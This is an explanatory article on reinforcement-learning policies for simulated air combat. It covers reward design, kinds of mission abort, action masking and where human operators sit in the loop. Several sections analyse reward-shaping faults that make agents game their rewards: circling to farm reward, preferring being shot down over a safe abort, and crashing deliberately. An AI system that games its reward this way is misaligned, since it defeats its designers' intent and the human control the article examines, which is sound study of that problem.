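# Autonomous drone decision-making in simulated combat: reward design, aborted missions and human oversight

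## What is a learned combat policy, and what does it mean to abort?

A learned combat policy is software that flies an aircraft in a fight using tactics nobody wrote by hand. At each moment, it maps what it observes to the aircraft's next action. Researchers train it by reinforcement learning, in which they run simulated engagements, score what happens, and let an algorithm adjust the software over thousands of attempts to raise the scores.

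In this setting, to abort means to give up a task before finishing it. An aircraft might turn away because its training rewarded retreat, because the attack would be unlawful, because a person ordered it to stop, or because a preset safety rule took over. All of these look the same on a radar screen, but they differ in who decided and why, and most of the argument about human control over such weapons is about that difference.

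### One simulated flight

*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) simulates a reconnaissance drone that must slip past patrols to a target area on a 10 km by 10 km map. The drone is unarmed, cruises at 25 metres per second and can sense other aircraft up to 2 km away. Five hostile drones patrol at 15 metres per second, and each can detect the reconnaissance drone at 1.5 km and attack it at 0.8 km. The flight succeeds if the reconnaissance drone comes within 1 km of the target.

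At every time step the policy receives an observation, a list of numbers giving the drone's own position and velocity, the target's position, and the enemy's position, velocity and distance. It outputs an action, here an acceleration and a rate of turn. The set of all possible actions is the action space. The simulator then advances one step and returns a reward, a single number. Getting closer to the target raises the reward a little, and reaching it raises the reward a lot. Entering a hostile drone's detection range, leaving the mission area or staying under attack for too long lowers it. An episode is one flight, from its start to the event that ends it. Fu and Yang trained on 40,000 episodes.

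The algorithm tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over the whole episode, with later rewards counting for less. Fu and Yang set the discount factor at 0.99, so a reward loses one percent of its weight with each step of delay. An arrival bonus 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. A detour therefore increases the return only if the penalties it avoids outweigh the amount the delay takes off the bonus.

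The policy also receives only part of the state, which is the simulator's full record of the situation. A hostile drone 3 km away is part of the state but out of range of the drone's sensors. This limitation, called partial observability, is normal in air combat. To address it, Fu and Yang used a second network that predicts an enemy's next position from its recent track, with a reported accuracy of 80%.

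In tests of 50 flights per method, the full system reached the target 88% of the time, compared with 64% for a plainer learning algorithm. These results warrant some caution because the paper also reports 69% and 77% for two older planning methods, and neither figure is possible with 50 flights.

### The same flight in symbols

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which has five parts, (S, A, P, R, γ):

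- S is the set of states the simulation can be in.
- A is the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function, the rule that scores each step or outcome.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the aircraft got there. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

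π* = arg max E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E stands for the average over everything chance might do.

This version assumes that the policy receives the complete state. Pierron and Lahire (2026) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* that the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process when the policy receives only local and incomplete information. This adds a set of possible observations and a function that determines which one the policy receives. The policy then has to act on its observations, often with some memory of earlier ones.

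Almost all the difficulties with aborting arise because none of the five parts is a mission, an order or a law. Designers who want any of these to affect what the aircraft does have to write it into the observations, actions and rewards, or limit the policy from outside.

### Why simulators, and why so many fighter jets

A policy that learns by trial and error has to fail many times, and Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the simulator a "safe-to-fail setting". Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, give the usual reasons for training in simulation: data from real aircraft is scarce and costly, and armed forces often classify it. Pierron and Lahire point out that militaries typically classify the performance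 of their radars and sensors too, so open research cannot faithfully reproduce the conditions it is meant to prepare for.

Much of this literature simulates aircraft that carry a pilot in real life. Dantas and colleagues use models of the F-16, and Selmonaj and colleagues base theirs on the French Rafale. The work still applies to drones, mostly because the formalism does not distinguish crewed from uncrewed aircraft. Software that flies a simulated F-16 receives numbers and issues commands, just as Fu and Yang's drone does. Pierron and Lahire accordingly treat fighters and drones of similar scale as one subject.

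The mechanisms carry over from one aircraft to another better than the numbers do. A small drone turns, senses and communicates differently from a jet. More importantly, it costs less to lose, so a commander might well send one where no one would send a crew. A retreat threshold tuned on one aircraft therefore can't be used to set the threshold for another.

### From scripted opponents to learned ones

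*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) traces research on automating air combat back to the 1950s. Some older approaches turned expert knowledge into rules, with a counter-manoeuvre for each situation. Others treated the fight as a pursuit game to solve mathematically. In the 1970s, NASA's Adaptive Maneuvering Logic program became one of the first to simulate one-against-one engagements by computer.

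The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built both scripted and learned opponents for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). The simplest, nicknamed Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed. A scripted opponent recognised the state of the fight and picked a matching tactic. If an enemy was closing from behind, for instance, it could slow sharply so that the enemy overshot. The most capable opponent had no script and learned by fighting earlier copies of itself, a technique called self-play.

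Eight teams entered their own software. In the August 2020 final, the entry from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin's. It then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The software had practised on billions of simulated dogfights, according to a trade-press report, Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

That was a milestone, but a narrow one. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the program's manager describing victory "in this limited environment". DeMay and colleagues list perfect state information among the contest's unrealistic features. The software received the opponent's exact position and motion, with no sensor noise. Gun damage depended only on geometry, with an aircraft losing health whenever it was inside a narrow cone between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead of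 its opponent's nose.

The rules also gave no reason to leave a fight. According to Pope and colleagues, a fight ended when either aircraft's health reached zero or after 300 simulated seconds, and the simulator's reward counted damage dealt. An aircraft that retreated could normally get a draw at best. The best-known result in the field therefore provides no evidence on whether a learned policy retreats when it should.

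Interest has grown quickly since. Pierron and Lahire counted 3 publications in 2017 with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title, and 48 in 2023. DARPA's follow-on program progressed to a live exercise with full-scale aircraft. Much of the newer simulation work involves teams. Dantas and colleagues train pairs of F-16s against other pairs. Selmonaj and colleagues train a layered system in which each aircraft has one policy for fighting and another for escaping, and a separate commander policy chooses between them. Each of these longer courses of action is technically called an option. With an escape option, the software can choose to leave the fight, which it could hardly do in 2020.

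### Four kinds of abort

| Kind | Who decides | For what reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival abort | The policy, as its training shaped it | The expected loss is too high | The commander policy in Selmonaj and colleagues' simulation switches an aircraft from fight to escape |
| Legal abort | A commander or operator; whether software could do it is contested | The attack would be unlawful or wrong | The truck under attack turns out to be an ambulance |
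| Stop order | A person with authority over the mission | Whatever reason that person has | An operator calls off a strike because a ceasefire has begun |
| Fail-safe abort | Engineers, in advance, through a preset rule | A fault, a lost link or a breached limit | The radio link drops and the drone flies home |

Of the four kinds of abort, only the survival abort tends to emerge from reward training alone, provided the drone is penalised for being shot down and has some way to escape. A legal abort can go against what the rewards favour, because the attack must stop even if the drone is safe and about to succeed. The person giving a stop order may know things that the aircraft's sensors could not detect, and does not have to explain the order. It must therefore take effect even when the policy's own calculations favour continuing.

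Real systems mix these categories. Dantas and colleagues let the learned policy control only the engagement itself. Hand-written branches for avoiding collisions, reacting to threats and returning to base run alongside it, and a branch with higher priority can take over. The collision rule is a fail-safe. The threat reaction serves as a survival abort, although it is programmed rather than learned. The training episode ends when another branch takes over, so the policy gets no experience of what follows.

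Aborts also differ in whether the aircraft is meant to resume the mission. In one of Fu and Yang's test flights, two hostile drones began to encircle the intruder, which detoured, waited for them to leave, and then flew on to the target. It broke off only temporarily, so the flight counts as a success. Abandoning the mission means going home with the task undone. Fu and Yang's drone has no incentive to do that, because its reward function doesn't reward a safe return and penalizes leaving the mission area. The same distinction applies to other kinds of abort: a commander can suspend an attack until the ambulance has passed or cancel it outright, and an operator can order a drone to hold or to withdraw. If a study reports only how often its aircraft "disengaged", readers can't tell whether they paused the mission or abandoned it.

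### Where the human stands

The operator is the person who supervises the system during a mission and can authorise or stop its actions. Military writers sort weapons by how much depends on that person:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected or approved.
- With a human *on* the loop, the system selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can intervene.
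- With a human *out of* the loop, the system, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human involvement.

These correspond roughly to the American categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, set out in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no internationally agreed definition exists and that the American ones are based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The American definitions may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

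For aborting, the three arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. With a human in the loop, an attack needs the operator's approval, so it stops if none is given. With a human on the loop, the attack proceeds unless the operator orders a stop in time. With the human out of the loop, nobody can give that order, and the machine aborts only in ways that somebody built or trained into it beforehand. After the 5–0 result, DARPA slides hosted by NDIA, a US defence-industry association, listed "where the human sits on the loop" as debatable.

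Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must keep real influence over, and responsibility for, the use of force. Governments share neither a wording nor a theory of it. British doctrine uses the phrase itself, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve such control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Days later, JURIST reported that a UN arms conference had fallen short of a mandate for a treaty because the United States and Russia were opposed (*UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

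## What does the policy observe, and what can it do?

Before training starts, designers choose which numbers the policy receives (its observation) and which commands it can give (its action space). Training is limited to these inputs and commands. For example, the policy can't learn to turn back when ammunition runs low if its observation leaves out how much remains, and it can't learn to hold fire, whatever the reward, if its action space doesn't include that option.

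### The usual observations

A combat policy mostly observes geometry. The central quantity is relative bearing, the angle between an aircraft's nose and the line to another aircraft, with 0° straight ahead and 180° directly behind. Relative bearing, distance and speed difference together show which aircraft is chasing the other.

Dantas and colleagues rely almost entirely on relative measurements between aircraft. Their two-against-two fight has five pairs of aircraft: four that match a friendly (blue) aircraft with an enemy (red) one, and the blue pair itself. For each pair, the policy receives the difference between the two relative bearings, the distance and the speed difference. These 15 numbers stay the same wherever the fight happens and whichever way the formation faces, so a tactic learned in one place works in another. However, each team is defending a point of interest, and the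 policy receives nothing about its own location and can't observe how far away that point is.

Other designs give the policy more information. In the two-dimensional simulation by Selmonaj and colleagues, the fighting policy also receives its map position, its remaining cannon rounds and rockets, and whether the next rocket is ready. It observes one opponent, while the escape policy observes the nearest two. In the same group's three-dimensional simulator, described in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), every flying policy observes only the nearest enemy, because information about extra aircraft might add noise and disturb fine control. This includes the defence policy, so an aircraft fleeing one enemy can fly straight towards another. None of these policies observes fuel.

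If the simulation models sensors, they limit the observation further. Of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire tabulate, 11 model no radar. One of the stricter systems limits each aircraft's radar to 20 nautical miles and communication between teammates to 6,000 feet. This kind of realism makes learning harder. In *ACE*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, Greco found that training became more sensitive to its starting point and to reward details as the simulation grew more realistic, and that partial observability was one of the causes.

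Dantas and colleagues also measured the effect of missing observations in a separate experiment on imitating a human pilot. A Brazilian Air Force pilot flew 30 simulated pop-up attacks, in which the aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives towards a ground target. Neural networks were then trained to predict the pilot's controls from either 16 quantities or only the seven that can be read directly from instruments. Using only the seven reduced the share of variation explained from 0.73 to 0.32 for a plain network, and from 0.97 to 0.67 for one that also received data from the previous few moments. Memory made up for part of the loss because speed and acceleration can be inferred from successive positions.

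### From the control stick to the choice of tactic

At the lowest level of action, the policy moves the aircraft's controls. In their three-dimensional simulator, Selmonaj and colleagues let it set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle and fire the cannon. The policy can do anything the aircraft can, including fly into the ground, and it has to learn to fly before it can learn to fight. Pierron and Lahire associate this level with greater realism but less stable training.

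At the next level up, the policy requests a heading and a speed, and conventional software works the controls. In the two-dimensional version by Selmonaj and colleagues, the policy chooses one of 13 heading changes, from 90° left to 90° right in steps of 15°, one of nine speeds, and whether to fire each weapon. An aircraft with both weapons therefore has 468 possible combinations. Aircraft can't dive to escape because their altitude is fixed.

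At the top level, the policy picks an option, such as defend, engage or attack, and another policy carries it out. Greco places disengagement at this level, as a tactical intention alongside pursuit and repositioning. Of the 22 studies in Pierron and Lahire's table, nine use only high-level actions, five use only low-level ones, and eight use both.

An action space can also lack an option to hold fire. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trains a policy to defend an area against 50 incoming drones with four ground-based weapons. The policy's only action is to pick a target for each weapon, and it cannot choose "none". At most, it could keep the weapons swinging between targets so that they never lock on. Somebody else has to decide to hold fire, and Palmas intends the software as advice for an operator, who can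 approve or change its choices.

### Two against two in the Brazilian simulator

In the main experiment by Dantas and colleagues, two pairs of simulated F-16s start head-on at 25,000 feet, 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. Each aircraft has a radar, a receiver that warns of enemy radar, a datalink and six missiles. In one version, only the blue leader learns, and its wingman follows expert-written rules. In the other, both blue aircraft use the same learned policy. The opponents follow rules in both versions.

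The policy chooses a desired heading and airspeed, each from a continuous range. The software holds each command for about five seconds so that the aircraft does not keep changing manoeuvre. At 300 metres per second, the aircraft flies 1.5 km before the policy can choose again. The policy has no launch command, and Dantas and colleagues do not explain what triggers a missile.

The main part of the reward compares where the two sides are pointing:

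angle reward = average over the four blue–red pairs of (θ_red − θ_blue) / 180°

Here θ_blue is how far the blue aircraft's nose points away from the red aircraft, and θ_red is how far red's nose points away from blue. A head-on approach scores 0. A blue aircraft directly behind a fleeing red one scores +1 for that pair, or −1 with the roles swapped. A second term adds a bonus when blue has both the better angle on its nearest opponent and the speed to exploit it. Neither term counts aircraft lost. Turning for home with an enemy in pursuit therefore gets the worst angle score, even when retreat is sensible.

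Both terms apply to the team as a whole. In early tests with individual rewards, aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. Dantas and colleagues describe those tests as qualitative, not as a controlled comparison.

They then compared four standard learning algorithms, training each one five times from different random starting points (seeds) for 500,000 steps:

| Algorithm | Result | Mean training time, one learner / shared policy |
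|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | Highest reward in both versions | 6.77 / 6.30 hours |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | Stable, but lower | 5.72 / 5.02 hours |
| Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) | Rose early, then got worse | 4.74 / 3.45 hours |
| Advantage actor-critic (A2C) | Little progress | 4.10 / 3.10 hours |

The algorithms ran almost entirely on a software library's default settings, so tuning might change their ranking. The results are reward curves and episode lengths, with no count of wins. Episodes end when any aircraft is eliminated, and PPO's were short. Dantas and colleagues interpret short episodes with high reward as a sign of decisive engagements rather than early losses. That is plausible, but the reward measures angles and speeds, so a count of who shot down whom would be better evidence.

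Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots watched recordings of the PPO policy and recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and adaptive targeting from their own training. Nobody had programmed the aircraft to cooperate, but the team reward favoured cooperation. The pilots judged the behaviour by eye, and the paper doesn't report how many pilots took part or describe a scoring method.

Dantas and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They had no real flight data to check the behaviour against and had not tested the policy with flight software or hardware. The simulated engagement is two-dimensional, so the results don't support claims about three-dimensional combat. The opponents never adapt, so the policy may have learned to beat only one predictable enemy. They could not compare the policy directly with earlier systems because those run on different, mostly closed simulators.

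### One learned branch in a scripted tree

The hand-written branches around the learned policy belong to a behaviour tree, a way of organising rules that became popular in the 2000s for controlling video-game characters. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) explain how it works in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*. Many times a second, the program works down the tree from its root. A *sequence* node runs its branches in order until one fails. A *fallback* node tries its branches from left to right until one succeeds. If collision avoidance is to the left of engagement under a fallback node, the program tries collision avoidance first on every pass.

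Every node returns only success, failure or "running", so designers can replace a branch without rewriting its neighbours. This allowed Dantas and colleagues to swap in a learned engagement node and leave the scripted ones unchanged, which keeps most of the system open to inspection. An engineer can read the rule that sends an aircraft home, which would be much harder if a neural network made that decision.

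### Where an abort can sit

In a system like this, an abort can be an ordinary action of the policy. In the Brazilian simulator, the policy can abort at any decision step by requesting a heading away from the enemy. It will do so only if training has made that worthwhile.

An abort can also be an option that a higher policy selects, like the escape option in the two-dimensional simulation by Selmonaj and colleagues. The commander policy there observes positions, speeds and angles but not remaining ammunition, although the two policies beneath it do. When it chooses whether to order a retreat, empty guns can only be inferred from how long the fight has lasted. A fleeing aircraft can still fire and kill, though it earns no reward for doing so. That may be acceptable when the abort is meant to save the aircraft, but it would be a serious failure after an order to stop fighting.

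Finally, an abort can come from outside the policy, when a higher branch of the tree, a run-time monitor or a person overrides it. An override works regardless of what the policy's rewards favour, and it can use information the policy never receives. However, an automatic override covers only the conditions someone anticipated.

### Reasons the policy cannot observe

Civilians, signs of surrender, the commander's intent and the operator's state are all missing from the observation lists in the studies by Dantas and colleagues, Palmas, and Selmonaj and colleagues (in both two and three dimensions), and from the list for Fu and Yang's reconnaissance drone. In Palmas's simulation, every flying object is a hostile drone by design. The tasks in Pierron and Lahire's table are combat, interception, strike, navigation and evading missiles. Other combat simulators may well include civilians, so these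 studies don't establish a gap across the whole field.

The consequence is more general, because it follows from the definition of a policy. Suppose a truck and an ambulance produce the same observation, o. The policy's choice, π(a | o), depends on nothing else, so it fires at both with the same probability. Penalising hits on ambulances during training doesn't help it distinguish them. Let a fraction p of such targets be ambulances, and let a hit score +1 for a truck and −c for an ambulance. Firing then pays on average whenever

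(1 − p) − cp > 0, which means p < 1/(1 + c).

If c is 9, the policy learns to fire when fewer than one in ten of these targets are ambulances. A larger penalty makes it fire less often at ambulances, but also at trucks.

Memory helps if the missing fact affects what the aircraft measures over time, as speed did in the pop-up experiment. Ambulances, for example, might drive differently from trucks. But a ceasefire signed an hour ago in another city may not affect any of the aircraft's measurements, and a policy cannot abort for a reason that makes no difference to its observations. Even if the observation includes the reason, the policy may not abort. A number that means "the operator has ordered a stop" is easy to add, but whether the policy acts on it depends on how it was trained.

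### Masking forbidden actions

Designers can also prevent a policy from choosing an action through action masking. A policy with a fixed set of actions gives each one a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual method, which replaces a forbidden action's score with a huge negative number. With four equally likely actions, masking one reduces its probability from 25% to practically zero and raises each of the others to about 33%.

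The common alternative to masking forbidden actions is to penalise them and let the policy learn to avoid them. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in a simple strategy game about harvesting resources. Masked policies reached the full score of 40 on every map size, while penalised ones did so only on the smallest map and only with a mild penalty. The heaviest penalty stopped the forbidden actions there, but the policy then harvested nothing. Palmas masks drones that have already struck or been destroyed by the defences, and reports that training needed about a tenth as much experience.

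A mask can use information that the policy lacks. Software that has the boundaries of a no-strike zone can mask the firing command inside it, and an operator's order to hold fire can mask it everywhere. But the mask needs this information at every step, and a simulator can supply it much more easily than real hardware can. For example, software can't mask an attack on a surrendering soldier until a sensor or a person has detected the surrender.

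Training with a mask is also risky if the mask later fails. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained policies with masks in a survival game and then removed the masks. The average score fell from 45.6 to −0.9, because the network had never needed to learn which actions were allowed. The drop was smaller in Huang and Ontañón's game, though the score still fell by more than half on the largest map. Zabounidis and colleagues largely fixed the problem by also training the network to predict the mask, which raised the score without the true mask to 43.2.

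Training without masks caused a different problem. The action of going down a staircase works only at a staircase, so the network learned almost everywhere else that it was useless. The action's probability at a staircase fell from about 2% to below 0.01%, and took most of the training to recover. The same could happen to breaking off an attack, which is also the wrong choice in most situations but essential in a few. Zabounidis and colleagues tested only games, but their proof requires only that the action be worse than some alternative in every situation the policy has visited so far, and that the network process the new situation much like the old ones.

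## How does the reward function shape its behaviour?

Designers of a reward function usually start with the outcomes they care about, then add smaller rewards to speed up learning. These additions can unintentionally make the drone more or less likely to retreat.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest combat reward is 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. It scores only what the designer wants, but learning from it is slow because an untrained policy gives mostly random commands and may fly thousands of engagements before it wins one by luck. Until then every episode scores 0, so the scores don't distinguish a near miss from a disaster. Researchers call such a reward sparse. AlphaDogfight avoided one sparse signal by scoring gun damage automatically, so the software never had to learn when to fire. Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that data on that decision is "really sparse".

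A dense reward scores nearly every step, for instance by how much closer the aircraft has come to its target. Adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping. The policy may learn to collect them without completing the task. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained software to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The bicycle went round in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius near the starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

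In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) deliberately set up the same fault in a small grid game. Their bonus rewarded moving closer to the goal but did not penalise moving away. By their calculation, shuttling between two neighbouring squares could earn about as much reward as reaching the goal. None of the 20 policies they trained with this bonus learned the task.

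### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Each step from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bicycle gains reward for making progress and loses reward for moving back, so it would lose on one half of the circle what it gained on the other.

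The proof is mostly cancellation. The first step of an episode adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, which counts for γ times as much, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps only the two ends remain:

total shaping = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The policy cannot affect Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the other term shrinks to zero. Every policy then receives the same total from shaping, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, can make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the problem.

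Simulated engagements do end, though. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) can then change which policy is best, because the policy's actions determine where the episode finishes. In the paper's example, one ending has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the final step is worth 100 + 10γ for the first ending and 1,000γ for the second. The second is worth more whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and practical systems use values close to 1.

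His remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if it ends only because time ran out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the more general requirement that the leftover term must not depend on the policy's actions, and describes a potential of zero as the standard way to ensure that. Giving every final state some other fixed potential would work only without discounting, because discounting would make the same value weigh more in a short episode than in a long one.

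### A hidden penalty for turning back

Suppose a drone starts 100 km from its target and the designer sets the potential at −0.1 per kilometre remaining, so the starting potential is −10. To keep the sums simple, γ is 1. The mission itself scores +20 for reaching the target, −4 for being shot down and 0 for breaking off safely.

| How the episode ends | Mission score | Shaping, if the final potential is kept | Total | Total, if the final potential is set to zero |
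|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone reaches the target | +20 | +10 | 30 | 30 |
| An enemy shoots it down over the target | −4 | +10 | 6 | 6 |
| It breaks off 50 km short | 0 | +5 | 5 | 10 |
| It flies home to its starting point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the drone aborts 50 km short of the target, its final potential is −5, which acts as a penalty of 5. Flying all the way home doubles the penalty to 10. The drone therefore scores higher if it is shot down over the target than if it aborts safely, although the designer rated a safe abort above a loss and never wrote a penalty for turning back. Setting the final potential to zero restores the intended ranking.

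With this correction, the potential jumps from −5 to zero when an episode ends 50 km out, so the last step earns +5 whether the drone broke off or an enemy shot it down. This makes no difference over the whole episode, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total however it ends. But a learning algorithm works from individual steps and short stretches of them, so early in training the +5 can wrongly reinforce crashing.

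Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this in a version of their game where stepping into lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned 0.12. With a potential based on straight-line distance, deaths in lava more than doubled during early training. The best policy never enters lava, and the theorem holds in their game apart from a small error at the time limit. But the theorem covers only the best policy, which training may take a long time to reach.

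### Rewards and penalties by the step

A penalty for every time step has the opposite effect. Designers add one to make the aircraft hurry. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per step, the reward for arrival is 10 and γ is 1. From 50 steps away, flying on is worth 10 − 5 = 5. From 150 steps away, it is worth 10 − 15 = −5, while ending the episode immediately is worth 0. The drone therefore gives up when it is far from the target, even if it faces no threat, and continues when it is near. An observer might well mistake this turning back for caution. If the penalty for being shot down is only 3, flying into enemy fire also scores better than completing the mission from 150 steps away.

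*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, notes that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a Leiden University thesis on simulated opponents for training pilots, describes a 2018 dogfighting system by Leuenberger and Wiering that gave the aircraft up to 0.1 per step for altitude, so that it would learn to stay airborne. Each bullet that hit the enemy earned 5, five hits destroyed the enemy, and the penalty for being destroyed was 25. Before discounting, 250 steps at maximum altitude earned as much as destroying the enemy.

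### The reconnaissance drone's reward

Fu and Yang sum four terms at each step. Three are the penalties already mentioned, for being detected, leaving the mission area and staying under attack too long. The fourth, the navigation term, combines the arrival bonus with λ × (d − d′), where λ is a fixed weight and d and d′ are the distances to the target before and after the step.

They describe the distance part of this term as potential-based shaping. The natural potential is Φ = −λd, for which the theorem requires a shaping term of λ(d − γd′). Their formula omits γ, so it matches this term only when γ = 1, but they trained with γ = 0.99. The difference is −(1 − γ)λd′, a penalty at every step of 1% of λ times the remaining distance.

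The drone incurs this loss on the manoeuvre it needs when patrols block its way. Suppose it backs off by 1 km, waits, and regains that kilometre 100 steps later. Backing off reduces its reward by λ. Regaining the ground adds λ, but discounting has by then reduced that to 0.37λ, so the detour loses 0.63λ in addition to what the drone loses by reaching the arrival bonus later. With exact shaping, it would lose only from the delay. The equations leave λ and the penalties as symbols, and the paper's table of training settings doesn't list them, so the size of the effect is unknown. The drone made several detours in the test flights, so the effect was evidently not large enough to prevent them.

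Setting γ to 1 would not correct the reward at the end of the episode, so a flight that fails far from the target would still finish with a lower total reward than one that fails close to it, as in the table above.

The drone can fly back the way it came, but the reward function gives it no incentive to return home, and its observations don't include a home position. The nearest thing to an abort is to circle indefinitely in a quiet part of the map, which scores 0 per step. Fu and Yang don't report how the unsuccessful 12% of test flights ended. A drone that circled safely until the test stopped would count as a failure, just like one the enemy destroyed.

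The full system averaged 0.24 exposures per flight, against 1.56 for the plainer algorithm. The paper's table gives these figures as counts, but its text gives them in seconds. An otherwise identical version without the network that predicts enemy movements averaged 1.15, so most of the reduction came from what the policy could observe rather than from the reward.

The system combines three specialist policies that Fu and Yang trained with different reward weights. The navigation specialist's reward ignores threats, the stealth specialist's balances all the terms, and the breakthrough specialist's heavily penalises continued exposure. At each step, every specialist estimates how much better than average each action is, and the software carries out the action with the highest estimate. Because these estimates are in units of each specialist's own reward, heavier penalties for the breakthrough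 specialist could put it in control more often, as well as change how it flies.

A simpler reward in Tovarnov and Bykov's *Reinforcement learning reward function in unmanned aerial vehicle control tasks* (2022) treats escape even less favourably. Their simulated quadcopter must reach a target point while a more agile aircraft tries to intercept it. The quadcopter earns reward for shortening the estimated flight time to the target, again with no γ in the formula. It loses 100 points and the episode ends if it is intercepted or leaves the map, so escaping over the boundary scores no better than being caught.

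### Quadcopters in Liège

In *Autonomous Drone Combat*, a University of Liège study, Hansen, Louette and colleagues simulated a duel between two small quadcopters. The study is also a chapter of Hansen's master's thesis, *Autonomous Drone Control* (2025). An attacker tries to reach a fixed target, and a defender tries to stop it by colliding with it. The defender gets 300 points for an interception and loses 300 if the attacker reaches the target. It also gets up to 1 point at every step for being close to the attacker, loses small amounts for speed and rotation, and loses 10 points if it crashes. The attacker's reward has the same structure.

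The penalties for speed and rotation were meant to produce smoother, more human-like flight. Without them, the drones flew very turbulently. Simulated motors don't wear out, and nothing else in the reward penalised violent control movements.

The crash penalty looks more troubling. Hansen and colleagues treat a crash as a win for the other drone, which suggests that a crash ends the episode. If so, a defender that is about to fail would do best to crash deliberately, because the penalty is 10 for flying into the ground and 300 for letting the attacker through. The paper doesn't report any drone doing this, and a defender still has a strong incentive to win when it can.

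The experiment varied the training opponents but kept the rewards the same. One set of defenders trained only against the current attacker, while another sometimes faced earlier versions of it. The final defender in the second group reached an Elo rating (the scoring system used in chess) of about 1,450, compared with 1,350 in the first. A 100-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about 64%. The improvement is evidence that training against varied opponents helps, but it doesn't show much about which parts of the reward helped.

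### Simulated opponents in Leiden

Toubman did compare reward functions directly. Two learning aircraft fought one scripted opponent in four scenarios, over 75,000 simulated encounters. The learning method chose tactics from a set of written rules and adjusted the weight of each rule after every encounter. Toubman tested three rewards:

| Reward | What it scores | Average final win rate |
|---|---|---|
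| Binary | 1 for a win, 0 otherwise | 63.5% |
| Domain | Mostly the result, with extra credit for the use of missiles and time | 62.5% |
| Air-to-air | The chance that each missile had of destroying its target | 71.5% |

The domain reward is the densest of the three in Toubman's comparison, because it gives some reward even for a defeat. However, the difference in win rate from the binary reward was not statistically significant, and learning was, if anything, slightly slower.

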